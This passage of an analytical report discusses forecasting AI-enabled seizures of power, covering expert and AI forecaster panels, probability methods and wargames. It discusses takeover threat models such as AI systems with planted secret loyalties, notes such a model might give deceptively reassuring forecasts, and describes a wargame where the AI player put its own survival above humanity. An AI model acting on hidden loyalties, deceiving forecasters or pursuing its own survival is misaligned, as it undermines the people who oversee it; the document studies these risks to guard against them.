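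One of its questions, which comes close to describing a seizure of power, asked how likely it was that by 2032 American voters would be unable to remove their leaders and no institution could effectively restrain them. The experts' average answer was 8%. Over six years, that is about 1.4% a year, seven times the upper limit that the rule of three gives for old democracies and about 35 times Treisman's estimate using Polity. Pessimism probably explains part of the gap. Because 8% is an average, a minority with very high answers could also account for much of it. But the experts could consider what had happened in Washington since 2025, which a count of past years without a seizure of power does not include.

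### How well people have forecast AI

A panel forecasting AI-enabled coups also has to predict AI progress, which forecasters have mostly underestimated. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but in the 2022 tournament the median superforecaster expected this in 2035 and the median specialist in 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

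Some forecasts were much closer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared a survey's forecasts of AI benchmark scores at the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. They were furthest off on a cybersecurity benchmark, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

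The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) suggests that underestimation has continued. In April and May, the institute's panel of AI experts predicted the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

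The same panel gave an 80% chance that AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation before 2100. If this happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Combined with the 80% chance, the experts' median implies a 40% chance by 2050. A panellist who believes those dates will give a low probability to any seizure of power before 2037 that requires such AI, perhaps without considering politics. If the dates are too late, that probability will be too low because of an error about AI progress rather than about coups.

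Skill at predicting AI may not extend to politics either. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions. The technical predictions, such as chatbots developing into agents, held up well, but most of the political and cultural ones did not. Once the question is split into steps, it would therefore make sense to give AI experts more weight on what the technology will be able to do, and political forecasters more weight on whether anyone would use it to seize power.

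### AI systems on the panel

AI systems can now forecast about as well as the best people, at least on ordinary questions. In a spring 2026 Metaculus tournament with 173 bots and 297 questions, professional forecasters finished only narrowly ahead of the best bots. A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points a question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between the best systems and superforecasters on its benchmark. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August AI systems held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup, including first. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

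Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price with the question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculates that 442 of the forecasters on the benchmark did worse on those questions than they would have by copying the price. None beat the price by more than chance could explain, although the superforecasters and one AI system came close. A question about AI-enabled coups would have no well-informed price to copy.

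AI forecasters would still be useful on a panel because they are cheap and can be asked the same question in fifty different ways, whereas human experts would quickly lose patience. The organiser can then check the answers for contradictions. For instance, the probability of keeping control for seven days must be at least as high as the probability of keeping it for 90.

AI forecasters also have weaknesses. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the areas where nobody yet knows how well they perform. In Bright Line Watch's comparison, one system's written reasoning showed that it had not assumed the event it was told to assume. Fifty copies of one model will also tend to make the same mistakes, so they can't be counted as fifty independent experts. And if a developer had planted a secret loyalty in a model, that model might give a reassuring answer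 about the risk of an AI-enabled seizure of power.

### Panels that have come close to the question

Two large panels have answered questions that partly overlap with AI-enabled seizures of power. Saeri and colleagues asked one panel of experts about "power centralization". The experts gave an 18% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were, and an 11% chance with practical, affordable safeguards.

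Those numbers are not estimates of the risk of a coup, because the definition covers any concentration of power and resources that AI brings about. Harm could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. An expert who expected a few companies to become ruinously powerful monopolies could have given a high probability without expecting anyone to overthrow a government.

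The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is closer to the question. Its panel forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's index would classify as authoritarian by 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, already are. The median expert expected little change overall, but if AI progressed rapidly, gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies would become authoritarian and a 5% chance that at least three would.

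To compare this with the coup record, suppose all eight had the same independent risk of 12% by 2040. The chance of at least two failures would be

1 − 0.88⁸ − 8 × 0.12 × 0.88⁷ ≈ 25%

and the chance of at least three would be about 6%, which is close to the panel's answer. A risk of 12% by 2040 is about 0.9% a year for each country, more than four times the upper limit of 0.2% for old democracies.

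The real risks would not be equal or independent, because India is much poorer than the other seven and an AI system that helped one leader take over might soon help another. The question also counts slow declines in which AI replaces nobody, and countries may enter or leave the top ten. Still, these experts thought rapid AI progress would make the past record of rich democracies a poor guide, citing surveillance, censorship and repression. These are tools for leaders already in office, so the forecast may be better evidence about executive takeovers than about plots by officers or companies.

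### Rare events and distant dates

The forecasts in Martin's data covered periods of 1 to 549 days. Someone good at predicting whether Serbia will become a candidate for EU membership by December may have no special skill at predicting how armies will be organised in 2036. We could not find out until 2036, and even then, if no coup had happened, that would hardly help us tell a good forecast of 0.1% from a bad one of 2%.

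The usual scoring method makes this worse. Tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 70% and a forecaster says 60%, the expected penalty for the error is 0.1², or 0.01. If the true probability is 0.1% and the forecaster says 2%, the expected penalty is 0.019², or about 0.0004. The second forecast is wrong by a factor of 20, but its penalty is less than a twentieth as large. People can therefore become superforecasters without showing that they can tell a 2% risk from a 0.1% risk.

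A logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a panellist gave to the actual outcome, would penalise the two errors much more equally, at about 0.02 each. Organisers who want to weight panellists for this subject should probably use it, and should include many test questions about unlikely events. If 150 events each had a true probability of 0.1%, usually none would happen, and a panellist who had given each 2% would then score clearly worse than one who had given each 0.1%.

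Organisers can also ask about nearer-term events that could lead to a seizure of power, such as whether, by the end of 2028, one operator will be allowed to command fifty armed vehicles, or any army will find a hidden loyalty in an AI system it has bought. Panellists who do well on such questions would show some skill in the relevant subject, but not that they can predict what a president or a general would do with the technology.

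## Weighting scenarios that depend on one another

After a panel has answered a question step by step, the forecaster has to combine several probabilities into one. The usual method is to list the routes to a seizure of power, split each route into steps, multiply the probabilities of the steps along each route and add the results. This gives the wrong answer if the forecaster ignores how the steps influence one another or how the routes overlap.

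### Multiplying steps and adding routes

For a route with steps A, B and C, the probability that all three happen is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Every step after the first needs a conditional probability, which is its probability if the earlier steps have already happened. For two routes, R and S, the probability that at least one succeeds is

P(R) + P(S) − P(R and S)

Suppose a president has a 3% chance of taking over with loyal AI systems, and a company head has a 2% chance of doing so with AI systems that have hidden loyalties. If both figures include a 1% chance that the two take over together, the total chance of a takeover is 4%, because adding the figures would count the joint takeover twice.

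Mistakes with steps can be much larger. Here are three invented events for one country over ten years, with their overall probabilities:

- A: machines come to make up at least 30% of the armed units near the capital (30%).
- B: the head of state gains the power to command armed machines directly, with no officers in between (40%).
- C: the head of state attempts an executive takeover (10%).

Multiplying 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 gives 1.2%, which would be right if the events had nothing to do with one another. But an automated army makes direct command more practical, and a head of state who had both would have a better chance of succeeding and so more reason to try. If B has a 70% chance once A has happened, and C has a 30% chance once both have, the answer is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 6.3%. That is about five times as high, although the overall probabilities of the three events haven't changed. (A 10%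 chance of an attempt is far too high for most old democracies, but smaller numbers would be harder to follow. The takeover could also still fail.)

### Three published estimates

In his August 2025 interview with AXRP, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He thought some of the steps were fairly likely, such as a very small number of companies building superintelligent AI and their chief executives using it to gain a bit more influence. He was less sure that an executive would go as far as planting a secret loyalty, or that the plan would work if one did. A military would probably use hundreds of specialised AI systems. A general-purpose model with a hidden loyalty would have to help build them so that its masters kept control, without reviewers noticing.

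Davidson suggested a 40% chance for each of two steps, which gives 16% for both. He gave no figures for two earlier steps, but if each had an 80% chance, the product of all four would be about 10%. The result is very sensitive to the two 40% estimates. If each could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, their product could be anywhere from 4% to 36%. Davidson also noticed as he talked that he might have to add the company-led route to the government-led one, which would raise the total.

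*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post by the pseudonymous author nonplus in Forethought's newsletter (26 November 2026), estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. More than half of that risk involves heads of government. The most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve a company leader alone add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The estimates have wide ranges and combine gut feeling with a simple model, whose inputs are also gut estimates.

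The third example is a flowchart of how American democracy might end, and it does not involve AI. The economist John Quiggin published it in *The end of US democracy* (Quiggin, 2024) about a week before the 2024 presidential election. He gave each branch a probability and arrived at a 54% chance that democracy would end. He invited readers to replace his numbers with their own.

The chart's 54% probability that democracy would end was an average over both election results. In *What are the odds of US democracy surviving Trump?* (2026), Quiggin recalls that the chart gave democracy a 30% chance of surviving if Donald Trump won. Trump's victory therefore raised the probability that democracy would end from 54% to 70%, although Quiggin's estimate for each result had not changed. If he had treated the election as a coin toss, the overall 46% chance of survival would imply a 62% chance under Kamala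 Harris, since half of 30% plus half of 62% is 46%.

Quiggin's 30% consisted of a 10% chance that Trump would govern constitutionally, 10% that the Supreme Court would stop him and 10% that popular resistance would. By January 2026, Quiggin had ruled out constitutional government and largely given up on the court, and he wrote that the chart now implied 10%. Whether that is right depends on what the three numbers meant. If each was a share of the original total, dividing the remaining 10% by the 80% of possibilities still open gives 12.5%. If each was the chance of rescue if the earlier routes had failed, 10% is correct, but the original total should have been 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The difference is small here but would matter a lot with larger probabilities.

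Quiggin also posted the chart on the group blog Crooked Timber. Some readers complained that he had not defined the end of democracy. Another said the branches were too binary, since a president could damage democracy but leave room for the opposition to win the next election. One reader compared the chart to the Drake equation, which multiplies mostly unknown quantities to estimate how many alien civilisations we might detect, and said nobody would know more after working through the chart than before. Splitting a guess into smaller guesses adds no evidence, but this criticism is too harsh, because a chart can show which step two people disagree about.

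The table shows how little the three estimates have in common.

| | Event | Place | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 10% | AI-enabled coup | United States | Nothing stated |
| nonplus, 23% | Fewer than 25 people control the future | World | Superintelligence this century, alignment solved |
| Quiggin, 54% | End of democracy, with or without AI | United States | Nothing, but he made it before the election |

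If sixty officers used robots to take over the United States, Davidson's event would have happened, but nonplus's would not, because the group would be too large. If a Chinese leader came to control the world, nonplus's event would have happened, but Davidson's would not. A slow slide into one-party rule without AI would count only as Quiggin's event.

Converting one estimate into another requires further guesses. Suppose there is a 40% chance that superintelligence arrives early enough for someone to take over by the end of 2036, and a 50% chance that developers have solved alignment by then. If the 23% also holds for such an early arrival, the result is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.23, or 4.6%. A forecaster interested only in democracies would also have to remove the routes that begin in autocracies, and add the risk that someone seizes power using less capable AI.

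### Cross-impact analysis

Since the 1960s, forecasters have had a method called cross-impact analysis for estimating how one event changes the probabilities of others. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed it from Future, a board game they designed for Kaiser Aluminum in 1966, in which each event that happened made others more or less likely. *The Use of Cross-Impact Matrices for Forecasting and Planning* (Rochberg, Gordon and Helmer, 1970) also presented it as a tool for planners, who can change one event and see how that affects the rest.

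The forecaster begins with a table of conditional probabilities, called a cross-impact matrix, for the three events in the example. Each row shows how likely the other events are if the event on the left happens.

| | Automated army | Direct command | Takeover attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall probability | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| If the army is automated | – | 70% | 23% |
| If there is direct command | 53% | – | 19% |
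| If there is an attempt | 68% | 74% | – |

The bottom row shows that a forecaster who learns only that there was an attempt should think it 68% likely that the army was automated. This doesn't imply that attempts cause automation.

A computer then simulates the future many times. The Millennium Project's *Cross-Impact Method* describes the first programs, from 1968, which worked almost exactly like the game. The program picks an event at random and uses its probability to determine whether it happens, then adjusts the probabilities of the events it affects and picks another. For example, if the program picks direct command first and it happens, the chance of automation rises from 30% to 53% and the chance of an attempt from 10% to 19%. A run ends when the program has gone through every event. After thousands of runs, the forecaster counts how often each combination of events occurred.

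If the program raises the other probabilities when an event happens but leaves them alone when it doesn't, every event becomes too common, because all the effects in this matrix are upward. If the program also multiplies the odds when two events have both happened, a takeover attempt occurs in about 14% of plays, although the panel said 10%. To avoid this, the program must also lower the other probabilities when an event doesn't happen.

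### Limits on conditional estimates

Probability theory restricts what a panel can put in the matrix. As with the panel's conditional questions, the overall probability of an attempt is a weighted average:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(not A) × P(C given not A)

The last term can't be below 0, and P(C given not A) can't be above 1. Rearranging gives

[P(C) − P(not A)] / P(A) ≤ P(C given A) ≤ P(C) / P(A)

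If the overall chance of an attempt is 10% and the chance of automation is 30%, the chance of an attempt given automation can be at most 33%. The calculated lower limit is negative, so the limit is zero. A panellist who says that an automated army would raise the chance of an attempt to 50% contradicts their own overall figure, because 0.3 × 50% is 15%, which exceeds 10%. They must either lower the 50% or accept a higher overall probability.

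The two halves of the matrix also have to be consistent with each other. The chance that automation and an attempt both happen is 30% of 23%, or about 7%. It must also equal 10% of the value in the bottom left cell, so that value has to be about 68%. The panel can choose only three of the six conditional probabilities freely, so if it fills in all six by intuition, they will almost certainly be inconsistent.

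Estimates can be consistent for every pair of scenarios and still be impossible as a set. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three companies a 40% chance of winning the sole contract to run an army's machines. Any two of these estimates are consistent, because they add up to 80%. But all three add up to 120%, and the total can't exceed 100% when only one company can win.

Even a perfectly consistent matrix of pairs does not give the probability of three events together. The matrix above has no entry for an attempt when the army is automated and the president has direct command, and it is consistent with any probability from about 4% to 7% for all three events. A forecaster who needs that number has to ask the panel for it.

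### Storing the same information in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each event is a node and arrows run from an event to the others it directly affects. Each node has a table of its probability for every combination of outcomes at the nodes that point to it. Martin explains that two events with no arrow between them are independent once the forecaster knows whether the events that link them happened.

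In the example, arrows run from the automated army to direct command, and from both of those to a takeover attempt. The army has a 30% chance of being automated. Direct command has a 70% chance if it is and a 27% chance if it isn't, which gives 40% overall. The third node has this table:

| Automated army | Direct command | Chance of this combination | Chance of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 21% | 30% |
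| Yes | No | 9% | 6% |
| No | Yes | 19% | 6% |
| No | No | 51% | 4% |

Multiplying the last two columns row by row and adding the results gives the overall 10%. The top row gives the 6.3%. Every entry in the cross-impact matrix follows from the same seven probabilities (one for the army, two for command and four for an attempt), which can't contradict one another.

For larger problems, a network greatly reduces the number of probabilities needed. Ten yes-or-no events can combine in 1,024 ways, so a full description needs 1,023 probabilities. A network needs at most 35 if no event depends directly on more than two others.

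A network can also separate what an event causes from what it is a sign of. A forecaster who learns that a president has gained direct command should raise the estimated chance of an attempt to 19%, partly because countries with direct command are more likely to have automated armies. Now suppose a legislature is considering a bill to grant direct command whether or not the army is automated. Passing the bill would leave the chance of automation at 30%, so the chance of an attempt would be 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 6%, or about 13%. This second figure is the one to use when judging how dangerous the bill is. The calculation assumes that the arrows represent causes and that the diagram includes every important common cause, such as a war that brings both automation and emergency powers.

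The arrows can't form a loop, but causes in politics often do. For example, automation might lead to direct command, and a president with direct command might then buy more machines. The usual solution is to give each event several nodes, such as one for 2028 and another for 2032, so that the arrows always point forward in time. This multiplies the number of probabilities the panel has to supply.

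More elaborate models aren't always more accurate. Martin tested Bayesian networks on 694,442 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, and they did better than logistic regression but worse than his rule for pooling the forecasts. This is only indirect evidence, because the networks linked features of the forecasts, such as a forecaster's past accuracy, rather than steps in a political crisis. Martin thinks the networks probably lost accuracy because he had to sort continuous measurements into categories. A forecaster who reduces an army's automation to a yes-or-no question loses information in the same way.

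### Finding combinations that hold together

People often find it easier to say that one development encourages another than to put a probability on it. In 2006 Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, published a method called cross-impact balances that needs only such judgements. The panel scores each influence from −3, strongly discouraging, to +3, strongly encouraging. Here is an invented example with three features of a country, each of which has two possible states:

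| | Effect on automating the army | Effect on direct command | Effect on strong oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated army | – | +2 | 0 |
| Crewed army | – | −1 | 0 |
| Direct command | +1 | – | −2 |
| Command through officers | 0 | – | +1 |
| Strong oversight | 0 | −3 | – |
| Weak oversight | 0 | +1 | – |

Oversight here means courts and a legislature that can overrule the president. The effect on the opposite state has the same size but the opposite sign, so an automated army has an effect of −2 on command through officers.

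The forecaster picks one state for each feature and adds up the scores each state gets from the others. A scenario is consistent if no feature is under pressure to change. For example, a scenario with an automated army, direct command and strong oversight is inconsistent. Direct command gets +2 from the army and −3 from oversight, a total of −1, so the country would tend to return to command through officers.

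Three of the eight possible scenarios pass this test. In one, the army keeps its crews, officers stay in the chain of command and oversight is strong. In the other two, the army is automated. On these scores, an automated army is stable only with officers and strong oversight or with direct command and weak oversight, and a country that automates its army could end up with either.

A single judgement can change this result. If strong oversight discourages direct command by 1 point instead of 3, direct command scores +2 − 1, or +1, and the automated army with officers and strong oversight is no longer stable. The method is therefore useful for finding the judgements a panel should debate. It doesn't measure how likely a scenario is, and a consistent scenario can be very improbable. A forecaster would use the method to choose which scenarios to assign probabilities to, then estimate those probabilities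 another way.

### Why detailed stories seem more likely than they are

A scenario becomes less likely with every added detail, but it often becomes more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. An invasion followed by a suspension can't be more likely than a suspension, because it includes one. But the typical estimate was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

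A story about a crisis with a rival power, a rushed purchase of robots and an illegal order could have the same effect on a panel. Organisers can reduce this effect by asking first how likely the general event is, such as any seizure of power by a head of state, and then what share of such seizures would follow the story. The detailed scenario then can't get a higher probability than the general one.

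People also tend to overestimate the chance that a series of likely steps will all happen. In an experiment by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, most people preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red to betting on a single draw from a bag that was half red. The chance of drawing seven reds in a row is only 48%. The best argument for splitting a story into steps and multiplying their probabilities is that it corrects this mistake.

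### How long chains lead to estimates that are too low

Multiplying probabilities can also overcorrect. In August 2015 Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage and multiplied them to get about 2%. Trump won, and events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, but a candidate who has survived five stages has shown that he is stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%.

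Suppose there is an even chance that AI turns out to be very useful to plotters. If it does, each of three steps has an 80% chance of success, and if it doesn't, each has a 20% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the chance that all three succeed is half of 0.8³ plus half of 0.2³, or 26%. A forecaster who multiplied the overall probabilities would get less than half the correct figure, even with the right probability for each step.

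Caution adds to the problem because few people like to say that something is 95% likely. If six steps each have a 95% chance, the whole chain has a 74% chance, but someone who rounds each step down to 80% will get 26%. Some steps may also be unnecessary. A plotter who fails to plant a secret loyalty in an AI system might bribe an administrator instead, so the forecaster should define the step as gaining control of the AI systems by any means.

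At each step, forecasters can imagine that all the earlier ones have already happened and ask what else would probably be true. If a head of state directly commands an automated army, the legislature has probably already failed to stop several things. Forecasters can also keep chains short, since three or four steps are usually enough to show where people disagree. They should also estimate the probability of the whole event directly before multiplying the probabilities of the steps. If the direct estimate is 5% and the product is 0.3%, at least one of them is wrong, and going back through the steps may show which.

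### Routes that overlap

The routes that Forethought described in 2025 can all be part of one plot, and nonplus's list includes a partnership between a head of government and a company. It may also be unclear who is in charge. *New 80k problem profile*, a post about an article on extreme power concentration, mentions the objection that most takeovers would involve both human and AI power-seeking, which would be hard to tell apart at the time.

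A forecaster who doesn't know how much the routes overlap can still put limits on the chance that at least one succeeds. If three routes have probabilities of 7%, 5% and 4%, that chance is between 7% and 16%. It is 7% if the two less likely routes succeed only when the most likely one does, 16% if no two can succeed together, and 15.2% if they are independent. Adding up small probabilities will therefore usually be wrong by less than a factor of three here, whereas ignoring the links between steps caused a fivefold error.

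Scenarios classified by who led the first seizure of power don't overlap, but their probabilities still depend on one another because one takeover can prevent another. Suppose a president and a company head would each have a 20% chance of seizing power over ten years if the other did not exist. If the two are independent, the chance that either seizes power is 1 − 0.8², or 36%, and each has an 18% chance of doing so first. If a new law stopped every president, the total would fall to 20% rather than 18%, because no president could seize power before the company head.

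Listing more routes can raise the total estimate even when the routes don't overlap. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely it was that a random death in the United States was from natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. If a panel gives every route at least 1% because zero seems overconfident, the total will be at least 12% with twelve routes and 20% with twenty.

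Organisers can check whether estimates for separate routes add up to too much by asking half the panel for the total probability of an AI-enabled seizure of power and the other half for the probability of each route. If the total is 4% and the routes add up to 9%, they should look for double counting first. If they find none, they can scale every route down by the same proportion, perhaps so that the sum falls between 4% and 9%.

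### Routes that nobody listed

Leaving routes out has the opposite effect, and people rarely notice it. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a list of reasons why a car might not start, ending with a category for all other problems. People who saw the full list put about 8% of failures in that category. Others saw a list that omitted the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Because those causes now belonged in the last category, they should have put about 47% of failures there, but they put only 14%. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake.

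Quiggin asked readers whether he had missed any crucial pathways, and they suggested several, including violent protests between the election and the inauguration. His three ways for democracy to survive (constitutional government, the Supreme Court and popular resistance) may have been incomplete too. After the November 2026 midterm elections, Gurri (2026) wrote in *Was Democracy Ever in Peril?* that the 2028 election had become drastically more secure. An ordinary election that protects democracy doesn't fit easily into any of the three, although Quiggin might count it as popular resistance. Writers disagree about how much the midterms settled. Beauchamp (2026) had argued since early 2025 that Trump was failing to undermine elections, but warns in *The new consensus about Trump and democracy is wrong* that Trump will pose a different kind of threat in 2027.

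A list of coups alone would also miss a scenario that Rose Hadshar of Forethought described to 80,000 Hours. In this scenario, voters keep electing whichever candidate offers them the most and are content because they are getting richer, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Whether this belongs on the list depends on the question being asked, but it would not count as a seizure of power if voters could still lawfully remove the oligarchs.

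Forecasters usually add a route called "other", but the car experiment suggests they will give it too little probability. They can estimate that probability better by testing their list on history. Suppose someone who had not studied the cases listed ways for democracies to fail, and the list covered 16 of 20 past breakdowns. It might well miss France in 1958, where the legislature lawfully voted in the leader the army wanted. If future breakdowns fit the list equally well, the forecaster should multiply the total for the listed routes by 20/16, so a total of 4% becomes 5%. The right multiplier for AI-enabled seizures of power is probably larger, because the people writing those lists have only imagined cases to work from.

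## Using wargames and simulations

Forecasters can also look for missing routes by running wargames. Players take the roles of decision-makers in an invented conflict, and each player's choices change the situation the others face. Armies have used wargames since the early nineteenth century, and AI researchers have used them since at least 2017.

### How a wargame works

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes three sizes of game. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, players answer questions about a situation that their answers don't affect. In a tabletop exercise, players' moves change the story. A full-scale wargame can take more than a week to play and a year to plan. The US Naval War College recently ran one with over 700 participants and nine 20-hour days of play, the largest in the college's history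 according to *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk).

In a tabletop exercise about a seizure of power, players might take the roles of a president, an army chief, the head of an AI company, a chief justice and the leader of the legislature. Each turn could cover three months. The players read a briefing, bargain in private and give the umpire their orders, some of them secret. The umpire works out what happens when everyone carries out their orders at once, then describes the new situation.

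The umpire may use their own judgment to decide whether a move succeeds, use a table that converts a player's resources into odds, or run a computer model. Many games then use dice. Suppose the president's takeover succeeds only if the army obeys, the court delays its ruling and the company keeps its systems running. If each of these needs a roll of 4 or more on a six-sided die, the takeover succeeds 12.5% of the time, compared with 3.7% if each needs a 5 or more.

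### Games about AI and political power

The best-documented game about AI and states is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise that Gruetzemacher and colleagues helped to create. Two teams play governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among new AI technologies. Each team also has scores for military, cyber and soft power, which affect its chances of success when the umpire resolves a move.

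Three umpires ran 43 of these games between September 2020 and July 2024, mostly with 8 to 12 players. The players came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and training courses, and at least 39 games included people working in, or training for, AI development or governance. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe common endings but don't count them. Often several teams built extremely powerful AI on the last turn, and a dice roll determined whether it was safe. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader. No team ever delayed releasing its AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the umpire offered that choice in almost every game.

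Some of these patterns bear on who might control a state. When the US government formed partnerships with AI companies, the companies often kept the power to decide whether to release the most powerful systems, while the government kept control of the armed forces. American companies also acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese ones did. But players frequently rejected the idea that one company could become rich enough to "capture the future". Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this may have been a realistic view of markets or a failure of imagination, and point out that the East India Company once had that kind of dominance. A panel of experts might dismiss company-led seizures of power for either reason, so organisers should ask them to explain very low estimates.

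Intelligence Rising has no separate teams for courts, legislatures or army officers. The designers tried adding other teams in early games, but those that could neither build advanced AI nor regulate it hardly affected the outcome. If the US government tries to nationalise a company, the umpire may represent opposition in Congress or the courts with a dice roll. The game can therefore show what governments and companies might attempt, but provides almost no evidence about whether judges or soldiers would stop them.

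*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) drew on about 25 tabletop exercises for its scenario of superhuman AI arriving by the end of 2027. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes a game based on this scenario. It had about a dozen players, and each 30-minute round covered a few months. Adler played the AI. Dice determined its values, which put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

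A participant in two variants of the game reports that in one, the United States led an agreement to pause AI development and the humans won easily. In the other, China wanted a pause but had too little leverage to get one, and the AI systems won easily. During a power struggle inside an American AI company in the second game, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and wrote the AI's standing instructions. Forecasters could ask experts who has that control in real companies.

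RAND has run "hundreds" of simulations of crises caused by advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour games with 50 participants in total, including current and former US officials. The participants played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second turn they learned that rogue AI agents were responsible. The games ended with recommendations rather than a winner, and the main finding was that the right response depended on who was behind the attack. Players wanted to deter China if it was responsible, but they needed its help if a rogue AI was. Officials might face the same problem if a plotter used secretly loyal AI systems, and could lose days preparing for a foreign attack.

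RAND has used the same format for other threats. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten games with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe three games in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. Players who advise a president or sit in a cabinet will normally assume that their government is trying to end the crisis, so an executive takeover is unlikely to come up unless the designers write it into the scenario.

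Nobody seems to have published a game about a leader, army or company that uses AI to take over a state. The closest match is the Democracy Futures Project, which ran five games in May and June 2024 about an authoritarian candidate who had won the US presidency. The games were not about AI. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI* quotes the Brennan Center, which hosted the games, as saying that the 175 participants included Republicans, Democrats, independents and veterans of the first Trump administration. One of the project's leaders wrote in The Bulwark that by the end the core institutions still looked the same from the outside, but the norms that held them together were crumbling. None of the coup lists would include an outcome like that.

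A participant objected in Peach Pundit's *How Federalism Could Stave Off An Authoritarian President* that the scenarios rested on "extremely caricaturized visions of Republicans". If that is right, the games may have exaggerated how far a real administration would go. But an organiser would have a reason to make the president determined if the aim was to learn how courts and states would cope with such a president. The results would then apply only to presidents of that kind.

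An earlier set of games seems to have anticipated events better. In June 2020 the Transition Integrity Project, which shared some leaders with the Democracy Futures Project, ran four games about that year's presidential election. In its August report, the project warned that Trump was likely to contest the result by both legal and extra-legal means. This warning was more useful than Przeworski's estimate, a month later, of 1 in 1.8 million. But Trump had already questioned the election in public, so people might have reached the same conclusion without the games.

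### Simulating a revolt, person by person

Computers can play out a conflict thousands of times if a modeller writes rules for how each person behaves. In an agent-based simulation, many simulated people follow such rules and respond to those around them. The best-known example for political violence is by Joshua Epstein, then at the Brookings Institution, a think tank. In *Modeling Civil Violence* (2002), people and police move around a grid, and a person rebels if

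H(1 − L) − R × P > T

H is the person's hardship, L is the government's legitimacy and R is the person's aversion to risk, all between 0 and 1. P is the person's estimate of the chance of arrest, and T is a threshold, often 0.1. The first term is the person's grievance and the second is the perceived risk of acting on it. The chance of arrest depends on what the person can see:

P = 1 − e^(−2.3 × C/A)

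C is the number of police in view and A is the number of rebels in view, including the person deciding. The 2.3 makes the chance of arrest 90% when one officer faces one rebel.

Suppose legitimacy is 0.5, and a woman has a hardship of 0.8 and a risk aversion of 0.5. Her grievance is 0.4, so she rebels if her chance of arrest is below 60%. The chance is that low only when there are at least five rebels for every two police officers. If she can see ten officers, she won't rebel until 25 other people have.

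Epstein's police never change sides, so his model already resembles a country with robot police. To represent human police, a modeller has to add a rule for when they refuse to act. Suppose there are ten officers, and one stands aside for every four people who rebel. Once 16 people have rebelled, the six remaining officers are too few to deter a potential rebel. If machines that never stand aside replaced the ten officers, she would need to see 25 people rebel before joining them. If the government used 20 machines, she would need to see 50.

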